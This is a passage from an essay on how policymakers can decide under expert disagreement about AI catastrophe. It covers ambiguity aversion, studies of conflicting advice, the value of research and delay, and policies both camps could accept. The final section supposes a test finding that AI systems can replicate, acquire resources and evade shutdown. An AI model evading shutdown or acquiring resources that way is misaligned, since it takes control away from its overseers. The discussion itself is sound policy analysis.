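The lower score is better, so she adopts the measure. If every expert had said 4.1%, doing nothing would have scored 67 and adopting the measure 70, so she would have done nothing. Her credence is 4.1% in both cases, so her decision changes only because the experts disagree.

*Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, by Millner, Dietz and Heal, applies a model of this kind to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The model's weakness is that its answer depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, the policymaker adopts the measure if she gives the concerned camp a weight above 25%. Raising expected losses to the power of 1.2 lowers that threshold to 13%, and squaring them lowers it to 0.6%. She can't determine which power to use from the experts' opinions. She also has to assign weights to the camps, which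 she may have hoped to avoid by using a range.

Elga has a more general objection to imprecise credences. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 30% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. At worst, each bet has an expected loss of $2.50, so a person who follows maxmin and considers them one at a time rejects both, even though taking both would guarantee a $5 profit. The person could avoid this by considering the bets together, but governments often assess measures separately, in different agencies and different years.

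### How people respond to conflicting advice

These rules are proposals about what people should do. Psychologists and economists have also tested what people actually do when their advisers disagree.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources that agreed on a vague message to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, even though the information was equivalent. They also found the contradictory sources less credible. But they were almost evenly split when the outcome was bad, and they preferred the contradictory sources when a bad outcome was likely. People may therefore dislike disagreement about a catastrophe less than disagreement about a prize.

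Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurance professionals in the United States to price cover for 1,000 homes against floods, hurricanes and fires. Each claim would cost $100,000. Two modeling firms supplied the probabilities. In the first version, both firms said 1%. In the second, both said between 0.5% and 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher in the second version than in the first, and 30% higher in the third, but the difference between these two increases was not statistically significant. For fires, disagreement led to lower premiums than an agreed range did.

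Some of the increase may come from averaging. The arithmetic mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so even an insurer who didn't mind uncertainty would have charged 25% more if they used a linear pool. With a logarithmic pool, the estimate would have stayed at about 1%. Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the expected loss from each premium to check for this, and still found higher charges. But the accepted version of their paper gives that loss as $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so they subtracted too little. Median premiums rose by at least 50%, which suggests that averaging doesn't explain the whole increase.

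Apart from any dislike of disagreement, an insurer also has a good reason to charge more when the probability is contested. If the probability is known to be 1.25%, claims from 1,000 independent homes will usually be close to 12.5, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, the average is still 12.5, but the standard deviation is about 8.3 because a mistake about the probability affects every home at once. A cautious insurer should charge for that extra risk. This reason doesn't apply to a policymaker facing a single catastrophe, because she has no pool of similar losses.

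*Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (Berger and Bosetti, 2020) comes closer to her situation. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Berger and Bosetti offered 80 negotiators and other participants from 49 countries €50 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. For another, one expert said all the balls were red and a second said all were black. The instructions said both experts had excellent track records. Participants could bet on either color, so someone who trusted the two experts equally had a 50% chance of winning with either urn.

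Even so, 41 of the 80 preferred the urn with known contents, 16 preferred the urn with contradictory experts and 23 were indifferent. Only 24 people avoided the urn when a coin toss decided whether it was all red or all black. Many of those who were not neutral about unknown odds handled the coin toss correctly. Berger and Bosetti conclude that their dislike of unknown odds did not necessarily come from a failure to calculate, and so may not be irrational.

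Being able to calculate doesn't make the preference rational, though. A participant who tossed their own coin to choose a color would have had a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contained, so they gained nothing by avoiding the contradictory experts. The policymaker can't use this strategy, because she can't choose to benefit from catastrophe. But the experiment gives her no reason to treat contested odds as worse than known ones.

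Theorists still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys alternatives to holding a single prior. In Berger and Bosetti's summary of the debate, defenders of ambiguity aversion argue that a rational person may lack the information that expected utility requires, while critics reply that ambiguity aversion can lead people to refuse information. The defenders are right that a policymaker can reasonably decline to give a precise probability, but that doesn't justify acting as if the worst estimate were true. Disliking disagreement for its own sake also looks more like a bias than a reason for choosing a policy.

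Policymakers should also be wary of favoring confident advisers. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) found that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty. If one expert tells a minister the probability is 99.99% and another says their uncertainty spans two orders of magnitude, the second may simply be more honest.

### Paying to find out

A better reason to let disagreement change a decision is that, if one camp is right and the other wrong, it may be worth spending resources to learn which.

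With equal weights and a 200-unit loss, as before, the policymaker adopts the measure because her average estimate is 10.1%. If she could first learn that the skeptics were right, she would skip it and be better off by 0.98 units. There is a 50% chance that they are right, so the information is worth up to 0.49 units to her, about half the cost of the measure. If every expert had said 10.1%, this research would be worth nothing because there would be no disagreement to resolve. Her credence is the same in both cases, as it was for the two bridges with a 5% chance of a crack.

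Research is worth this much only if it can change what the policymaker does. The best crux in the 2023 debate was whether METR or a similar group would find certain dangerous abilities in AI systems. Averaging the estimates of the median pair, Blake and Yael, gives 15.4% if such abilities are found and 9.8% if they are not. Both figures are above her 5% threshold, so she would adopt the measure either way. Combining the estimates with a logarithmic pool instead gives 3.0% and 2.1%, so she would reject it either way. Resolving even the best crux would therefore not change this decision, though it could change one with a different threshold.

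Waiting can be valuable for the same reason as research. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 units but might cause the 200-unit catastrophe. At 10.1%, releasing it now has an expected value of 10 − 20.1 = −10.1, and never releasing it has a value of zero. Now suppose that a year's delay costs 2 units and reveals which camp is right. There is a 50% chance that the skeptics are, in which case she releases the system for an expected gain of 9.76. The value of waiting is

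0.5 × 9.76 − 2 = 2.9

Waiting is better than either alternative. It is slightly better even for someone who gives the concerned camp only an 8% weight, and so has an average estimate of 1.7%. For that person, releasing the system now is worth 6.6 and waiting is worth 7.0. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Waiting has option value here because a government can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe.

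The example optimistically assumes that a year is enough to settle the dispute. At 10.1%, waiting is better than rejecting the system only if the chance of learning the answer is above 41%. At 1.7%, waiting is better than immediate release only if that chance is above 84%. Eight weeks of debate and three years of rapid AI progress have not come close to settling which camp is right, so a delay without a plan for learning something is hard to defend on these grounds.

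Delay can also cause irreversible losses. A less careful rival might release a similar system first, or a pandemic might kill people whom better AI would have saved. If waiting a year had more than a 6.5% chance of causing a 200-unit loss, immediate release would be better even for the person whose estimate is 10.1%. For the person whose estimate is 1.7%, a 0.2% chance would be enough. Anyone who calls for caution must also estimate the risks of delay, and those estimates are no easier to check.

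In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues that there is at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, because people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. The argument needs only small probabilities, so it avoids the dispute between the camps.

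A commenter objects that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, and that current methods aren't leading there. Chappell replies that superintelligence is more likely than usual in a decade when AI surprises almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. After the progress of 2026, 1% looks like a low estimate. The commenter also objects that researchers can't study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell says he doesn't know enough about safety research to answer this. The objection is harder to dismiss for distant systems than for the AI agents that companies already sell.

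The argument supports less than it may seem to, because a 1% chance of building something that humanity might not survive means a smaller chance of catastrophe. If superintelligence, once built, had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the overall risk would be 0.1%. At that probability, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk of a 200-unit loss would be worth 0.02 units. That is enough to justify cheap research, but expensive restrictions would require a higher probability or a larger loss. Chappell leaves open what form the response should take.

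### Justifying a decision to the public

A policymaker could have a sound private estimate and still be unable to defend a law based on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should not use existential risk probabilities for this reason. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict what people may do based on disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models must therefore be able to explain the risk to the people who lose out from the restriction.

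Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to allow this. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of a large one, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. The third way is to rely on forecasters' judgment, but forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers guesses that give vague fears a false precision. People also disagree about what the numbers mean. For example, Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as techno-optimistic.

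A track record can't show that these probability estimates are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score. They add that scoring severely penalizes underestimates when a rare event happens, but nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction.

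This is a strong argument against passing a law because a survey's median was 5%. It is less convincing as an argument against restrictions in general. Another commenter on the essay noted that uncertainty affects both sides. Allowing companies to build a dangerous technology also relies on a controversial belief, that the risk is small enough to accept, and it exposes people who reasonably reject that belief to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, so they set aside ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

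Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI, but she has more sympathy with the essay than most people who share that worry. Her *Science and speculation* (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because looser rules would be easier to abuse. She thinks that if governments relaxed the expectation that policy should rest on established science, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than thoughtful AI safety laws. The drawback of this strictness is delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, roughly eighty years before scientists reached even a rough consensus.

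Cotra believes these norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed" when applied to AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In one trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with later tools, the design no longer worked because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

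Cotra nevertheless sees a chance of a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and everyone now knows the answers. Camps with different priors could reach the consensus she hopes for by agreeing on which findings are strong evidence, which is more realistic than agreeing on a probability. But even that agreement won't come automatically, because the 2023 participants disagreed about how much some findings would matter.

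### Asking for more than a probability

If single probabilities hide too much, a policymaker could ask experts for a range instead. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, they might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

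In Lohn's terms, the 1/6 is Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 is Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance. An expert's view then has three parts that add up to 1: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it.

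Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons. One who assigns 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe, 0.75 to the evidence against it and 0 to ignorance has a probability of 25%. So does one who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, though this expert is admitting to knowing almost nothing. Experts with different probabilities could also agree on the evidence for catastrophe. Before their debate, the skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 study had medians of 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both could assign 0.0005 to the evidence for catastrophe if the skeptics assigned 0.4995 to the evidence against it and the concerned group only 0.0015. They would then disagree about how good the reasons for reassurance are. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these figures.

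When the method combines experts' estimates, the result depends on how they interpret the remaining probability and which rule combines them. Suppose two experts give catastrophe 15% and 20%. If they are ignorant about the remaining probability, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they instead regard it as evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The 4.2% comes from multiplying the experts' odds, which treats both estimates as evidence of safety because they are below 50%. Lohn acknowledges that this variety of results is an important shortcoming.

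Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high figures might motivate more aggressive policy, but a high Plausibility can simply mean that nobody knows much. Treating that as evidence of danger is as much a mistake as inferring safety from uncertainty. The brief's practical advice is sound and doesn't depend on the mathematics. Policymakers should ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe, as well as how likely it is. The answers would help show whether a low estimate reflects good evidence against catastrophe or just a lack of proof of danger.

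### What both camps could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Preparing for smaller disasters meets this standard. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both thought such a disaster more likely than not by 2050. If a measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a 20-unit loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds 50%, so both groups should support it. Governments could, for example, require companies to report serious incidents and protect their most capable systems from theft. These measures might also reduce the risk of takeover, but skeptics can support them without believing that.

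Independent testing should appeal to both camps too. Skeptics in the 2023 debate wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems before worrying about it, and Cotra wants more research on what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor favor forecasts of AI milestones and studies of how AI changes people's actual work, because researchers can check the results. This work costs much less than restricting AI development, and its findings could inform many decisions.

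Restrictions themselves are harder to agree on, but a government could adopt some in advance and apply them only if tests reveal a specified danger. Suppose a restriction would cost 10 units, halve the risk, and take effect only if evaluators found that AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030. The median concerned participant put the chance of that finding at 25%, and the chance of catastrophe if it occurred at 25%. On those estimates, the restriction would prevent an expected loss of 25 units once in effect. The median skeptic put both probabilities at 1%. The skeptic would consider the restriction a waste of money if it ever took effect, but would expect it to cost only 0.1 units on average. That expected cost is low enough to make a compromise reasonable, provided that both sides agree beforehand on which test results count.
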